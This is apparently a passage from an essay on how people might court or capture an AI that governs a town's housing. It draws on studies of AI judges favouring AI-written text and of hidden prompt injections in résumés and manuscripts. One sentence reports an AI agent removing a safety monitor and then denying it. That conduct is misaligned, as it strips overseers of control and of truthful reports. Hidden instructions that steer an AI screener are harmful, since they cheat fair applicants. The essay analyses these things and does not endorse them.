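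Modest shifts like these can change who wins when there is a cut-off. In one experiment, 27% of participants would have passed a threshold of 6 out of 7 under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

The participants were guessing what the algorithm favoured, and their guesses were easy to change. After the researchers asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to judge emotions and intuition, those participants described themselves as slightly less analytical than people assessed by a human did. Rumours about what the AI favoured could therefore shape behaviour in Kelby as much as its actual rule.

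People may also put less effort into work that a machine will judge. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a person would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94). Their captions were 12 to 21% of a standard deviation worse than the other group's captions of the same length. They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools (roughly 20%, against 10%).

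This looks more like padding a form than courting a ruler. But the stakes were small, and people would presumably take more care when applying for a house.

### AI judges that prefer AI writing

Applicants may do better by having the right AI write for them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific abstracts (78% for models, 61% for humans) and film summaries (70% and 58%). There were only 13 human judges, and the models are now old. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people would have to pay for good AI writing to avoid losing out.

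In hiring, the size of this disadvantage seems to depend on the information the AI has about an applicant. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models produce their own versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Telling the judging model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63%.

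Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications in 414,000 evaluations. When the judges saw only the letters, those by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. When the judges also saw the candidates' CVs, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two in 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones only because of the model they had used. Letters by small models that run free on a laptop scored lowest.

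Kelby's AI would know far more about each resident than a CV contains, so polished writing might help very little. Presentation would matter more for things the AI didn't observe directly, such as how lonely someone was or why she wanted a sea view.

### Text hidden from people

Some job applicants hide text from human readers in their résumés to influence AI screening. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such text in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. More than 90% of the hidden passages were extra content, such as lists of skills, and the rest gave the AI instructions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 academic manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. One excuse was that the hidden text was meant to catch reviewers who used AI improperly, but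 the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests.

Hidden text in a résumé works only if no person notices it, so an applicant can use it without the loss of dignity that comes with flattering a dictator in public. It may also stop working as soon as somebody builds a detector, and the company that supplied the résumés already uses two.

### What would replace the courtier

Presenting oneself well would still help. But while a courtier had to read one man's moods and control his own temper for years, an applicant to an AI needs to know what raises a score, which someone else can find out and sell.

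People who sell this knowledge would find it harder to keep charging for it than court brokers did, because a broker's friendship with a minister was hard to copy. Advice about wording can reach everyone in Kelby by the evening, and once everyone follows it, nobody gains an advantage. The applications may also become less useful. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that AI had made written applications so easy to produce that they no longer revealed much about ability. As a result, high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. An adviser could keep charging only by staying ahead of the others, perhaps by running a better AI than her customers could afford.

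Residents might also act together to change what the AI observes. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* mentions Uber drivers who coordinated to trigger surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber's software sets when demand exceeds the supply of cars. The drivers were influencing a formula, so they did not need to persuade a manager. Kelby's residents have no labour to withhold, but if the AI used their requests to plan the town's budget, 500 of them might get harbour lights by all asking in the same week.

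The most ambitious groups would try to influence how developers train the AI. They could lobby the developers, answer public consultations, publish material that a future model might learn from, or organise people to rate the AI's decisions. Praise might matter again if the AI learned from ratings, because residents who gave high marks to decisions that favoured them would be teaching it to make more such decisions.

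### Why the AI's principles become the main prize

Unlike a better application, which helps one person once, a change in what the AI values affects every later decision without further effort from the people it benefits.

Suppose 200 long-standing residents would each gain 30 credits a year if the AI gave more weight to how long someone had lived in Kelby. Together they would gain 6,000 credits a year. If they value each year's credits at 0.9 of the previous year's, a lasting change is worth 60,000 credits to them. If the money comes equally from the other 39,800 residents, each loses about 0.15 credits a year. The 200 therefore have a strong reason to organise, while hardly anyone else has a reason to attend a meeting about it. If they succeeded, they would have captured the AI without deceiving it about any application.

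Developers now write down many of the values they want their models to have, so these documents are an obvious target for anyone who wants to influence the AI. Their political importance depends on who can change the AI after it takes over. If some engineers can retrain it, they control it, and people would court them instead of the AI. If nobody can retrain it, people have to fight over its principles before it takes over, without anyone born later having a part in it, and the winners may keep their advantage for as long as the system runs.

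If the AI could revise its own principles, residents would have good reason to argue with it about fairness. This might be healthier than flattering a housing officer, but people with better personal AI advisers might win more of the arguments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states that "humanity should be in control" of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. It also rules out using the models for large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, chiefly faithfulness to human intent, but left these commitments unchanged. The new version adds that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what they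 "really" want. An AI that governed Kelby by itself would break these principles even if it treated people kindly.

The Spec also ranks the people a model serves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on the model direct it within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. If Kelby's housing office built its service on such a model, the office's instructions would outrank a resident's, and the resident might never see them. The 2025 version gives developers this latitude partly on the theory that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That is reasonable when users can go elsewhere, but Kelby's residents can't.

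OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also argues more generally against AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few".

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is more direct about refusing orders. It tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request, according to a passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. If the training worked, this would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse to join a coup. But "illegitimate" can be read in many ways, and a group that wanted more power would gain from a narrower reading.

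Anthropic can also remove the passage. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the constitution and "can rewrite it tomorrow". A Lawfare article argues that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that this document doesn't set out to do so. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for training the model, not a source of legal liability.

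In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. That seems right while people can still correct the model by other means. The same flexibility would be dangerous in Kelby, where a quiet amendment could decide who gets a house.

Outsiders have already started trying to influence these documents. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts, has published *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with its new Spec. These efforts are open and fairly modest. If models controlled people's incomes, people would spend far more money on influencing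 these documents, and would probably spend some of it secretly.

### Principles on paper and in practice

Persuading a company to change the document that describes how its AI should behave may not change how the AI does behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. Constantin adds that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

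The hiring experiments show how a model can acquire a preference that nobody wrote down. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average even when it could see the CVs, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 points above. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own letters. Employers don't want a judge that favors its own writing, and they couldn't tell which models do this by reading a developer's principles.

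Kelby's residents could learn more by testing the system. They could submit pairs of applications that state the same facts but differ in wording or district, and compare the results. This would take hundreds of applications and a way to submit them under invented names, which could be difficult if the system had delivered every baby in town and had records of their births.
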